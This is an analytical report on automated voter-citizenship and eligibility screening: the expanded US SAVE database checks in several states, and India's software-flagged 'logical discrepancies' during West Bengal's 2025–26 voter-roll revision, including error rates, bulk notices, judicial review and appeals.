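In 2012 Florida had to sue the Department of Homeland Security to get federal citizenship records. In 2025 the department began offering them free to every state through an expanded version of SAVE, and the Trump administration pressed states to check their whole voter rolls. States could now check their suspicions against a federal source before announcing them, but many used SAVE to produce the list of suspects, so they still needed a second source to check it.

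### The 2025 overhaul

SAVE dates from 1987 and originally helped agencies decide who qualified for benefits such as unemployment insurance. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain why election offices rarely used it before 2025. It charged for every query and accepted only one person at a time. Each query needed an immigration number from DHS, which election offices rarely have. SAVE also returned nothing on citizens born in the United States, because it did not search Social Security records. Fewer than a dozen states had agreements to use it for voters, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*

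In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS, which runs SAVE, had 30 days to comply. USCIS got access to Social Security data with help from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. In May, USCIS (2025) announced that election offices could search by Social Security number and submit many cases at once. The agency later accepted just the last four digits and added State Department passport records. SAVE looks people up in these databases, which does not require machine learning.

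David Jennings, a senior USCIS official, told activists on a video call that June that his team had tested the new version and released it to users in two weeks, according to a recording that ProPublica obtained. By October 2025, state voting agencies had submitted more than 46 million queries. A year later, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

### How a citizen comes back as a possible noncitizen

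A hypothetical woman came to the United States with a green card in 2012 and got a Social Security number that year. She became a citizen in 2019 and registered to vote. In September 2025, her state uploaded its voter roll to SAVE, including her name, date of birth and the last four digits of her Social Security number.

SAVE first checks Social Security's citizenship data, according to emails that ProPublica and The Texas Tribune obtained. If she had been born in the United States, the search would probably end there and confirm her citizenship. But Social Security recorded her as a noncitizen in 2012, which was correct at the time, and nobody has updated the entry. Several audits have found that the agency's citizenship data are often out of date, particularly for immigrants, who tend to get their Social Security numbers well before they naturalize.

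SAVE then searches other databases. If she has a U.S. passport, passport records would clear her, because she had to prove her citizenship to get it. But DHS gained access to those records only around the end of 2025, after the first states had uploaded their rolls, so SAVE could label a voter with a passport a noncitizen in October and a citizen in December.

The best evidence is in DHS's files, since DHS handled her naturalization. To search them, SAVE needs the identification number DHS gave her as an immigrant. The voter roll doesn't contain that number, and SAVE can't always find it by other means. A USCIS employee explained this problem to Missouri officials and said improvements could take until March 2026.

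If she has no passport and SAVE can't find her immigration number, it flags her as a possible noncitizen based on a 13-year-old entry. This contextual error is odd because the department running the search already has the record that would correct it.

Some citizens have no such record. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) gives the example of a child born overseas to American parents who never applied for a certificate of citizenship. It adds that Social Security's data on people born in the United States are also incomplete, because the agency started recording citizenship only about 40 years ago. A passport would settle most of these cases too, so after passport data were added, the citizens most at risk of a wrong flag were probably those who had never had a passport.

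### Texas sends out 2,724 names

Texas had uploaded its entire roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE by September 2025. Its secretary of state, Jane Nelson, who called the new access to federal data "a game changer", announced in October that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens, about 0.015 percent of the roll.

After its 2019 search, Texas had reason to expect naturalized citizens on this list, and it had a good way to find them. Its driver's license agency requires proof of citizenship from anyone who registers to vote while getting a license, and it keeps copies. The Texas Tribune reported that at least 193 of the 565 flagged voters in seven counties had applied to register through the agency. Some of the 193 may have registered there by mistake, but the agency should have had a document for nearly all of them that would help show whether they were citizens.

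Nelson's spokeswoman, Alicia Pierce, said the office had not reviewed SAVE's results before sending them to counties because it is not an investigative agency.

The lists went out while counties were running early voting for the November 2025 election. One county official wrote to colleagues that a state employee had instructions not to tell counties about their lists until they were less busy. Counties handled the lists differently, so a naturalized Texan's chance of staying on the roll depended partly on where she lived. Some counties waited for clearer directions, while others did not know how to investigate and mailed notices. In Anderson County, clerk Dee Wilcher gave people who didn't reply "many chances" and did not remove them right away. Denton County removed everyone who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, although its elections administrator, Frank Phillips, suspected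 that most of the people on his list were citizens.

Counties that asked the license agency often got useful answers. The agency had proof of citizenship for three of the nine flagged voters in Potter County and 11 of the 97 in Travis County. Several county officials told reporters that they had not thought of asking.

State officials also came to doubt the data. Contreras (2026), in *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*, reports that Nelson wrote to USCIS in April 2026 to make sure it was using the most accurate records. The belated check of license records ran from May 4 to June 16. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, told counties on July 29 to reinstate the voters the check had cleared, and acknowledged then that some of SAVE's information was inaccurate. But she said that most of its data agreed with the license agency's, according to a recording The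 Texas Tribune obtained.

On September 15, the state reported that 578 of the 2,724, or 21 percent, were citizens. It confirmed 506 of them through passport information that USCIS had added to SAVE after the state's first search, according to a state press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Texas could have avoided most of the known errors by waiting a few months for the passport data, or by repeating the search before any county mailed a notice. Anthony Nel, the Denton County voter who lost his registration while waiting for a passport, may well have been among the 506. Hanna reports that he was replacing an expired passport, so the State Department already had a record of him as a citizen.

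*Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Texas secretary of state's office also announced it had referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the state attorney general. Separately, on the same day, state and federal officials announced charges against seven people in Tarrant County whom they accused of voting illegally.

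Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) cut its count for Texas from 2,724 to 117. The original figure was too harsh on the voters listed, but the new one is too generous, because it includes only people the state referred for possibly having voted. It leaves out any noncitizen who registered by mistake and never voted. The state has neither publicly cleared nor referred 2,029 people, three quarters of the list, and at least a few of them probably are noncitizens. In Denton County, 14 of the flagged voters had marked on their application forms that they weren't citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway.

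### Missouri suspends voters first

Missouri began with a narrower search, submitting about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt, and had results by October 2025. In early November, USCIS sent Missouri and four other states corrected results, saying that some of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens.

Later that month the state sent its counties lists of flagged voters based on the corrected data. It told them to change those voters' status so that they temporarily could not vote, and said it would verify the results in the meantime. The secretary of state's office defended this as lawful during an investigation, although the laws it cited do not directly address citizenship. The suspensions may also have broken the state's agreement with USCIS. If Missouri accepted the same terms as North Carolina, it could not act against a voter until any required additional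 verification was complete. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether barring voters before checking SAVE's findings was a problem, he said that was a "good point".

County clerks soon found errors, often because they knew their voters. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received 74 names and pulled the registration forms. The second form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony. On a group call, other clerks said they had recognized neighbors and colleagues. Old registration forms are easy to check and can contain clues that no federal database has. They are less useful when someone registered by mail, and clerks in a large county will recognize few of the names.

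After taking legal advice, the election board in the city of St. Louis did not change the eligibility of its flagged voters. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House, saying there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

In early January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters SAVE had wrongly flagged. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33, so at least 81 percent of the flags in St. Louis County and 55 percent in Boone County were wrong. The people still listed had not been confirmed as noncitizens. The state planned to ask them for proof of citizenship once it had finished its review and give them 90 days to reply, three times as long as Texas allows.

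It isn't clear why St. Louis County's error rate was so much higher than Texas's. Fewer noncitizens may have registered there, in which case the same number of wrong flags would make up a larger share of the list. The suspensions may have kept few people from voting, because they lasted from November to early January, when few elections are held. The same order could have done far more harm in October of an election year.

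### Utah and Maricopa County

Utah audited its voter roll in April 2026, after USCIS had added the passport data. Friedman and Orey report that the state found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million registrations. Together they make up about 0.0026 percent of the roll, roughly a sixth of the share that SAVE initially flagged in Texas. The comparison isn't quite fair to Texas, because Utah's figure came after an audit and Texas's came before any review. This suggests that ranking states by the first number each one announced would be misleading.

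In Maricopa County, Arizona, SAVE flagged 137 of about 2.6 million registered voters. The County Attorney's Office investigated the 60 who had a record of voting. In September 2026 it announced that 52 of them (87 percent) were citizens who had been wrongly flagged and eight were noncitizens who had voted at least once in the past 16 years.

That rate probably doesn't apply to the other 77 people. Many naturalized citizens register because they want to vote, while a noncitizen whom a clerk registered by mistake may never find out. Flagged people who have voted are therefore more likely than the rest to be citizens. Prosecutors and politicians are also most interested in the people who have voted, which is a good reason to check their records before saying anything in public. Even if all the other 77 were noncitizens, 38 percent of the county's list would still have been wrong.

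### The Bipartisan Policy Center's study

On December 7, 2026, Jack Friedman and colleagues at the Bipartisan Policy Center published a study of SAVE. Stella (2026), in *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*, calls it the first systematic study of the system. They found that SAVE had flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked, and that 22 percent of the flagged voters were citizens. The 22 percent figure covers only four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data, according to Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*. The researchers treat it as a minimum and think the real share is probably higher.

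If the 22 percent error rate among flagged voters held for everyone checked, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 0.004 percent of voters, or one in 25,000. SAVE can make so few errors overall and still be wrong about many of the voters it flags, as the precision formula predicts when the problem is this rare. The risk is also uneven. If a million of Texas's 18 million registered voters were naturalized, and nearly all of the 578 known errors were among them, SAVE wrongly flagged about one naturalized voter in 1,700 and almost nobody else.

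The center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the sole arbiter of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. The state results support both conclusions. SAVE flagged 2,724 of 18 million Texas voters, few enough for people to check properly. At an hour per voter, the 177 counties with flagged voters would have needed about 15 hours each on average. A county with the license agency's documents and its own registration forms could have resolved many of the cases in that time.

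Stella objects that the center's verdict may distract from the harm SAVE could do to voting rights. Some states may notice only the word "valuable" and ignore the rest of the sentence, but that would not make the finding wrong. A more basic gap is that nobody seems to have measured how many noncitizens SAVE misses.

### Why the error rates differ

The published figures for SAVE's accuracy range from terrible to excellent, mainly because they are shares of different things.

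| Figure | Share of what? | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018% | All the voters checked, in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study | Voters SAVE flagged |
| More than 5% | Flagged voters in 97 Texas counties | Those known to be citizens by February 2026 |
| 21% | All 2,724 flagged voters in Texas | Those known to be citizens by September 2026 |
| 22% | Flagged voters in four jurisdictions | Those found to be citizens |
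| 87% | Flagged voters in Maricopa County with a record of voting | Those found to be citizens |
| 98% | SAVE records that agency staff reviewed by hand in 2025 | Those the staff verified correctly |

The 5 percent comes from a survey by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. They contacted the 177 Texas counties with flagged voters, and 97 supplied data after checking license records or mailing notices. The figure is the share of flagged voters whom the counties had already identified as citizens, so citizens who had not answered a letter were counted only in the denominator.

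A county that counts only the flagged voters who prove their citizenship as errors will underestimate the software's error rate, especially when few citizens reply. Suppose the software flags 100 voters, 40 of whom are citizens. The county writes to all 100, and ten of the citizens send proof. The county cancels the other 90 registrations and reports that 10 percent of the flags were wrong, when the true figure is 40 percent.

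In Denton County, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens, 14 had said on their forms that they weren't, and 58 cases remained unresolved. The share of wrong flags could therefore be anywhere from 14 percent (12 of 84) to 83 percent (70 of 84). Among the 26 resolved cases it was 46 percent, but those may not be typical, since citizens who have a passport at hand can reply more easily.

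Citizenship letters may get an even worse response than Wisconsin's postcards did. The Texas Tribune reports that few people in Texas replied, and that at least one county official thought reports of immigration officers arresting U.S. citizens might be one reason.

The Texas figure rose from 5 to 21 percent mainly because the state checked passport and license records instead of waiting for voters to write back. The two figures also cover different sets of counties. The rise therefore doesn't mean that SAVE got worse between February and September. The 21 percent is a minimum because 2,029 cases remain publicly unexplained.

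According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS data show that staff verified records correctly in 98 percent of manual reviews in 2025, down from 99 percent in 2024. DHS also cut its target from 99 to 97 percent. These figures can't be applied to SAVE's mass searches, although the newspaper took the decline to mean that SAVE was flagging thousands more citizens. If SAVE had wrongly flagged citizens in 2 percent of the first 46 million voter queries, it would have made 920,000 wrong flags. At the rate in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study, it would have flagged only about 8,300 people in total, rightly or wrongly. Staff who review a case by hand may also have an immigration number or a document from the voter, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of an automated search that has neither.

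### The agency's defence and criminal referrals

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, acknowledged in February 2026 that the system can't always find the latest citizenship information for people born abroad. He argued that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can and leaves states to decide about everyone else. He denied that the agency had launched the new version recklessly or without testing.

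Broderick is right that election offices make the final decision. But Texas left the investigating to its counties, and some simply sent letters to the voters. Nobody there had independently checked SAVE's result before a voter opened the letter, and some voters may not have opened it.

Besides returning results to election offices, USCIS refers voters whom SAVE flags as noncitizens to DHS for possible criminal investigation, Broderick told a conference. Falsely claiming citizenship to register is a crime, so there are legitimate cases to pursue. In January 2026 a USCIS spokesman put the number of referrals at about 10,000, out of 49.5 million registrations checked. If 22 percent of the people referred were citizens, the agency referred about 2,200 citizens for investigation. That estimate is rough, because nobody has published an error rate for the referrals.

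A mistaken referral may be harder to undo than a mistaken cancellation, because a county can restore a registration the same day it receives proof of citizenship but cannot close a federal investigation.

Public announcements can also mislead, because people can easily mistake the number of flagged voters for the number of illegal voters. Singh (2026) warns in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that misusing the tool could erode trust in elections and disenfranchise people. Even if every flag were correct, the results wouldn't support claims of widespread noncitizen voting. By February 2026, seven states with about 35 million registered voters had reported their results, and SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 people, or about one in 8,300.

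### The court rulings and the position now

Voting rights groups challenged the overhaul in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. They said that USCIS had expanded the system without first telling the public, as the law requires, how it would collect, store and use the data. In June 2026 a federal district judge ruled that the program violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and blocked the 2025 changes. The case mainly concerned whether the government could lawfully pool and share the records, rather than how accurate they are.

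DHS switched off some of the new features to comply. A different federal judge then ordered it to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio because of an earlier settlement with those states. Elsewhere, officials could keep investigating people SAVE had already flagged, as Texas did over the summer.

On September 25 the Supreme Court lifted the district judge's order, allowing the expanded program to resume. Declare reports that states could use it only to check individual voters until after the November election, because federal law forbids mass checks of the roll so close to an election. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026) predicted little effect on how officials run elections and perhaps a small improvement in the rolls. That seems to have been about right for the midterms. Five weeks before Election Day, the search for noncitizens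 had not led to enough removals to affect the results, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

SAVE may be better used to check voters one at a time than in mass searches, where its result is both the reason to doubt a voter's citizenship and the evidence for that doubt. A clerk who already has a specific reason to doubt one voter, such as an old license record, can use SAVE as a second source and can ask the voter for an immigration number that makes DHS's own files searchable.

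With the election over, states can probably upload whole rolls again, and the administration is likely to encourage them. In June DHS reportedly considered making anti-terrorism grants conditional on a pledge to check voters against SAVE. In a second report, which Stella also describes, the Bipartisan Policy Center argues that election offices can't rely on SAVE in the long term unless Congress explicitly authorizes this use. The center suggests adapting Help America Vote Verification, which the Social Security Administration set up in 2004 to verify people who register with a Social Security number. That system doesn't currently check citizenship. The center thinks a modified version could be more accurate than SAVE, but one that relied on Social Security's existing citizenship entries would make the same mistake about the woman who naturalized in 2019.

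## India's flagged voters, 2025 to 2026

In the Indian state of West Bengal, software flagged about one in six voters, compared with about one in 5,500 flagged by SAVE in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study. Indian officials then had a few weeks to review more than 13 million cases before a state election.

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India, which runs the country's national and state elections, announced a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls. Every voter had to return a form to stay on the roll. The Commission began in Bihar and later extended the revision to 12 other states and territories, including West Bengal, which voted in April 2026. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission had the power to hold such a revision, according to News On AIR's *Supreme Court upholds legality of ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of electoral rolls* (2026). The petitions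 concerned the original order for Bihar, so the ruling settles little about the software the Commission later used in West Bengal.

(Indian sources count in lakh, or 100,000, and crore, or 10 million. A report of 1.36 crore voters means 13.6 million.)

### Linking voters to the 2002 roll

After Bihar, officials stopped collecting documents from voters at the start. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*, the Commission changed the form to "map" each voter to the previous intensive revision, which West Bengal had held in 2002. People on the 2002 roll cited their own entry, and younger voters cited a parent's or another relative's. Those with no link were "unmapped" and had to prove their eligibility with documents. This was a sensible way to spare most voters the paperwork, as long as computers could read the old roll.

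West Bengal's draft roll of December 16, 2025 had about 3.2 million unmapped voters. Two days after officials began sending these voters notices, the state election office admitted in an internal letter to "sporadic errors" in its digital copy of the 2002 roll, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists. Some people were unmapped only because of these errors. Officers could excuse them from a hearing after finding their names in the paper roll.

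For voters who did have a link, the Commission had also used software to find "logical discrepancies" between their forms and the old roll. By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal, or 17 percent of the electorate, according to internal records that The Reporters' Collective obtained.

### How ordinary families break the rules

| What the software flagged | How an eligible voter could trigger it |
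|---|---|
| The relative's name differs from the 2002 roll | The family spells its name differently in English |
| A parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | The father was 46 when the voter was born |
| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | Two generations in a row had children at 19 |
| More than six voters cite the same relative | The voter has six siblings |
| The voter's name does not fit the recorded sex | A clerk ticked the wrong box |

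The Collective reported these rules. The Supreme Court of India's January 19 order in the main lawsuit over West Bengal's revision, *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India* (2026), lists nearly the same rules but sets the maximum age gap between parent and child at 50 years. The Collective found no published manual that would show which figure is right.

A senior official told The Reporters' Collective that names were the main problem. Most of the 2002 roll was on paper and in Bengali. The Commission digitised it, software converted the Bengali names into English letters, and another program compared the result with the new forms. But families often spell their names in English according to custom. Many members of the Oraon tribal community spell their surname Xalxo, but the software rendered it as Khalkho and flagged a mismatch. It also flagged people who had shortened Mohammed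 to Md or Sheikh to Sk, or who now used Chatterjee instead of Chattopadhyay. Local officers said that minor inconsistencies far outnumbered serious ones.

Nobody seems to know how often the computers misread the old roll. An official told The Reporters' Collective that the digitisation could have been 95 percent accurate or 60 percent. If errors had prevented one entry in five from matching, they alone would have produced roughly as many flags as West Bengal had. Ages are as easy to misread as names. The Bengali numeral 4 looks like a European 8, so a program could read a father's age of 43 as 83. His daughter, who was 17 in 2002, would then seem to be 66 years younger than him.

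The rules on ages and family size would produce false positives even with perfect data. In the 1960s Indian women had nearly six children on average, so families with seven or more children were common. The Collective's wording also suggests that the limit of six covers everyone who cites the same ancestor. If so, the software would flag all seven descendants of a man whose four children and three grandchildren cite him.

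The Commission defended the rules by telling the Supreme Court in January 2026 that two people on the old roll each had more than 200 supposed children, seven had more than 100, ten had more than 50 and another ten had more than 40, according to CDJ Legal News' *West Bengal SIR shows ‘logical discrepancies’ that defy scientific possibilities* (2026).

These links were plainly false, and the Commission had good reason to investigate them. Some voters may have borrowed a stranger's entry to avoid the paperwork, and some clerks may have typed the wrong serial number. But those 29 people account for at least 2,000 links, a tiny part of the 13.6 million flags. A limit of 40 children would have caught them all without flagging any family of seven. A voter with a false link can still be eligible, but has to prove it in some other way.

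### Whether the software was artificial intelligence

The software's tests are fixed rules that subtract ages, count relatives and compare names, so it would be mostly wrong to call the software artificial intelligence. Programs that read scanned text or convert names between scripts often use machine learning, and their mistakes would have carried over into the tests. The Commission has not disclosed which programs it used for those steps.

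In 2018 the Election Commission introduced software that uses machine learning to look for duplicate registrations. It compares names, relatives, ages and addresses, and can also match photographs. The Commission's 2023 manual told officials to run it on the whole roll. But The Reporters' Collective reports that in November 2025 the Commission told the Supreme Court that the results varied in accuracy, that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates, and that it had last used the software in 2023. In Bihar it had relied on voters to declare that they were registered only once.

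The Collective ran its own search and found 1.4 million suspected duplicates on Bihar's final roll. These are also only flags, and many are probably wrong, but its reporters confirmed several by visiting the voters. One man still had two voter cards on the final roll even though the Collective had written about him during the revision. The Commission may have been right to distrust its program, but it offered no test results. Within about three weeks, the Commission had flagged 13 million West Bengal voters with another undocumented program.

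### Notices signed in bulk

By law, electoral registration officers, one for each constituency, make decisions about the roll. Booth-level officers work under them, each covering the area around one polling station. At first the Commission planned to summon only unmapped voters, and it let local officers overlook small errors. The Hindu reported that the number of logical discrepancies had fallen to 9.5 million by January 2, and the Commission told journalists informally that 2.4 million of the voters concerned would receive notices. The Commission then changed course, and the Supreme Court recorded about 14 million notices in its order of January 19, with 13.6 million voters in the logical discrepancy category.

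The Commission told the court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". But two officers, one in Kolkata and one in Nadia district, told The Reporters' Collective that they were signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day with the help of a few deputies. At that rate, one person working alone for eight hours would have about six to seven seconds per notice.

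A senior official said that an officer would open the Commission's software, see how many notices it had generated for an area, and give the command to print them. Asked whether this counted as applying one's mind, the official said it was "a question of degree, I suppose."

These accounts are anonymous and come from a few places, but the official totals support them. West Bengal has 294 constituencies, so the average officer had to issue about 48,000 notices, or more than 2,000 a day even over three weeks.

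Many of these officials knew that the flags were unreliable, so this was not quite automation bias. They passed them on because they had no time to check and were afraid of making a mistake. An officer was unlikely to be blamed for an unnecessary summons but could get into trouble for letting an ineligible voter through. "I will not risk it," said a booth-level officer who had delivered notices even where names differed by a single syllable. Another thought half the people summoned from his area could have stayed at home if he had been allowed to choose.

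Hearings fell behind almost immediately. By January 24, with the final roll due in three weeks, officials had prepared over 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million people had attended hearings. The Reporters' Collective found that officials summoned nearly 800,000 voters to hearings in one district on the Bangladesh border.

In January the Supreme Court tried to make the process fairer by ordering officials to display the names of flagged voters in village and ward offices, give people ten more days, hear them when they brought their documents, and certify what they had handed in. Voters could also send a representative, including a party's local agent. These protections were useful, especially for people who worked away from home. But earlier that month district officers had asked the Commission for written guidance on what would resolve a discrepancy, and The Reporters'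 Collective reported that they had received none, so voters could bring their documents without knowing which ones mattered.

### Madhya Pradesh

The same software flagged 23.5 million voters in Madhya Pradesh, which is 41 percent of the electorate and more than twice West Bengal's rate. Madhya Pradesh has no international border, so illegal migration is a poor explanation for the high rate. Differences in old records, spelling or family size seem far more likely, though nobody appears to have published an analysis.

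Accounts differ on what happened to these flags. The Reporters' Collective reported that the scale of the lists surprised officials, who gave up trying to check everyone, though it later wrote that all 12 states and territories were following similar procedures. According to LiveLaw's *'If Winning Margin Is 2 % & 15% Couldn't Vote?'* (2026), Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court said in April that the Commission had introduced the logical discrepancy category for West Bengal and departed from its practice elsewhere. But the Madhya Pradesh list shows that the software flagged people there too. The difference in West Bengal may have been the decision to summon nearly everyone who was flagged.

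### Judges take over the review

By February the Commission and West Bengal's government, then run by the Trinamool Congress party, were accusing each other of bad faith. One dispute was over whether the state had supplied officers senior enough to decide the cases. The Supreme Court of India described a "trust deficit" between them. On February 20, with both sides' agreement, it gave the remaining cases to serving and retired judges, to be assisted by state officials and the Commission's observers.

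About 6 million cases went to these judicial officers. Registration officers had presumably settled most of the others. The court first expected the work to take a week or ten days, but by March 9 the judges had decided only about a million cases. The Supreme Court of India noted that some 700 judges were already working through weekends with their leave canceled. By the end of March they were deciding nearly 200,000 cases a day, according to Verdictum's *Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals For Voter Revision*. If 700 judges each worked a twelve-hour day, they had about two and a half minutes per case.

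They finished in early April. Millennium Post's *SC refuses to defer voter roll freeze despite 20L exclusions* reports a lawyer's figures for the first 4 million or so cases, in which about 45 percent of the voters were removed from the roll. The final result was similar, with 2,716,393 people removed, according to the Commission's return, which the Indian news site The Wire examined.

The Supreme Court held that, because the judges belonged to neither side, their findings outweighed the presumption that a voter already on the roll belonged there. Independence does protect against political favoritism, but a judge with two and a half minutes and an incomplete file is in much the same position as the reviewer described earlier who had only the driver's license record.

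Two men's appeals, which The Wire read, suggest that files were incomplete or that judges had no time to read them. Md Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force officer, has a passport and was on the 2002 roll. He says his name disappeared from the roll on March 27 without notice or a hearing. Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant, was notified that his father's name didn't match the 2002 roll. He brought the constituency, part and serial number of his father's entry to the hearing but still lost his registration. These are the men's own accounts, and no tribunal had ruled on either appeal by August.

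West Bengal redrew and renumbered its constituencies in 2008, so Anwer's father appears under a constituency that no longer exists. The Wire suspects that this kind of change caused false mismatches. That's plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation because the change affected the entire state.

### Appeals that came too late

The Supreme Court of India also set up 19 appeal tribunals of retired judges. They opened on April 13, ten days before the first round of voting, with more than 3.4 million appeals already waiting. The court ordered that people could vote if they won their appeals by April 21 or April 27, depending on when their area voted. To decide them all by April 27, each tribunal would have had to handle nearly 13,000 appeals a day. By May 14, after the election, 12 of the tribunals had decided a total of 6,581 appeals, according to ThePrint's *Tribunals dispose of 6,581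 appeals so far* (2026).

The court refused to let removed voters vote while their appeals were pending. It reasoned that objectors could then demand that voters whose inclusion they were appealing be kept from voting too, which would undo the judges' work. This treats appeals against removal and appeals against inclusion as equivalent. But in November the court told the tribunals to hear removed voters first. In an order quoted by Roy in *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list*, it wrote that challenges to other people's inclusion involved no urgency and could wait.

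In April the court could have ordered something like Ohio's provisional ballot, with officials setting votes aside until the tribunals ruled. But slow appeals could then have left many close results undecided for months.

The tribunals' reversal rate is hard to establish. In the first 6,581 decisions, they allowed 61 percent of appeals and rejected 19 percent. By August 7 they had decided 82,782, and 75,443 of these, or 91 percent, ended with the voter on the roll. The figures come from the state election office's reply to a request from an opposition member of parliament. Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far* treats them as appeals by excluded voters, but The Wire notes that, according to a footnote, the total also includes appeals against inclusion. A voter whom the state counted as "included" may therefore have won an appeal against exclusion, or may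 have stayed on the roll because someone else's appeal to remove them failed.

In November a lawyer for the petitioners, Prashant Bhushan, apparently told the Supreme Court that about 93 percent of the decided appeals against deletion had put the voter back on the roll, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*. That figure comes from one side of the case, and the decided appeals may have been unusually strong. Many people Akhtar knows spent thousands of rupees on a lawyer, and voters with good documents are more likely to do so. The tribunals could have avoided this uncertainty by hearing a random sample of a thousand deletions first.

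Results also varied widely by district. In Birbhum, 173 decisions left a voter on the roll and 1,091 left one off. In North 24 Parganas, all 277 decisions favored inclusion. Some tribunals may have been much stricter than others, as some Washington counties were with signatures, or the tribunals may have heard different kinds of appeal.

The number of removed voters who appealed was in dispute for weeks. *80% Appeals In Tribunals Challenge Voter Inclusion* (Jain, 2026) reports that in August a lawyer told the court that only 700,000 of the 3.8 million appeals came from removed voters. From this, The Wire calculated that three quarters of the people removed had never appealed. In September the Commission put the number of appeals from removed voters at 2.2 million, with another 1.6 million challenging people's inclusion, according to *Of 38 Lakh Appeals, 22 Lakh Filed By Excluded Voters* (Jain,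 2026). If that is right, around 80 percent of the removed voters appealed.

In some places, few removed voters appealed, even though the average was higher. In the constituency of Lalgola, judges removed 55,420 voters, but the tribunals received only 7,615 appeals of all kinds, so at least 86 percent of those voters had not appealed. They had 15 days to do so, and some had never heard why they were removed. The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper, quoted a senior official as saying that removed voters who had not appealed would also lose their state welfare benefits, while those who had appealed would keep them until a tribunal ruled.

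The tribunals had decided 102,231 appeals by mid-September, according to The New Indian Express' *37.18 lakh electoral roll appeals still pending before tribunals, EC tells SC* (2026). At their average pace up to August, about 700 a day, they would need more than eight years to decide the 2.2 million appeals from removed voters.

Kolkata and Howrah were due to hold municipal elections in December 2026. In October, five removed voters asked the Supreme Court to speed up their appeals, saying they had received neither a notice nor a reasoned decision (Jain 2026, *SIR-Deleted Voters Move Supreme Court For Expeditious Disposal Of Appeals*). On November 23, the court ordered the Commission to add tribunals and told the tribunals to prioritize Kolkata, where, according to Bhushan, more than 200,000 people had lost their registrations. Few of them are likely to have an answer before the city votes.

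### Whether the removals changed the election

The BJP, India's national governing party, won West Bengal from the Trinamool Congress. A lawyer for a Trinamool member told the court in August that in 31 constituencies the BJP's margin over Trinamool was smaller than the number of deleted voters. In one, the margin was 401 votes and 8,785 voters had been deleted.

This doesn't show that the Trinamool Congress would have won those seats. If 5,000 of the 8,785 were eligible and 4,000 of them had voted, the party would have needed about 55 percent of their votes to overturn the result. That could easily have happened, but nobody knows how they would have voted. Justice Bagchi suggested comparing the margin only with the number of deleted voters who had appealed, on the view that the others had accepted the decision. His test would miss eligible people who never received a notice or couldn't manage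 the online form. The Trinamool lawyer replied that the Commission had not released the figures needed to apply the test.

### How many of the flags were wrong

The table shows the numbers at successive stages of West Bengal's review. They don't follow directly from one another, because the Commission changed its software during the review and the judges also heard some unmapped voters' cases.

| Stage | Number |
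|---|---|
| Flagged for logical discrepancies, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| Still flagged on January 2, 2026 | 9.5 million |
| In the category on January 19 | 13.6 million |
| Cases sent to judicial officers | 6.0 million |
| Removed by judicial officers | 2.7 million |
| Appeals from excluded voters | 2.2 million |
| Appeals of all kinds decided by mid-September | 0.1 million |

Petitioners put the total number of voters deleted during the revision at about 9.1 million, but this software did not cause all of those deletions. More than 5.8 million of the voters dropped off earlier, when officials collected the forms, and judges removed another 2.7 million. Registration officers may have removed some of the remaining roughly 0.6 million over a discrepancy.

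If officials were right to clear everyone else, these figures mean that at most 24 percent of the software's 13.6 million flags were correct. That upper limit assumes that all 3.3 million people removed after the draft roll were ineligible and that every one of them had a logical discrepancy. If the tribunals' 91 percent applied to everyone the judges removed, the share would be about 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is speculative, but even 24 percent would mean that more than 10 million eligible voters came under suspicion.

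### Which communities lost voters

The Wire reports that 70.2 percent of the names on the Commission's published lists of people removed by the judges are Muslim, based on a classification of surnames. Muslims make up 23.6 percent of the state's electorate and 27 percent of its population. Depending on which share is used, a Muslim voter was six to eight times as likely as other voters to be on the lists. The classification must contain errors, because some Bengali surnames, such as Mondal and Biswas, are common among both Hindus and Muslims, but the errors would have to be enormous to explain this gap.

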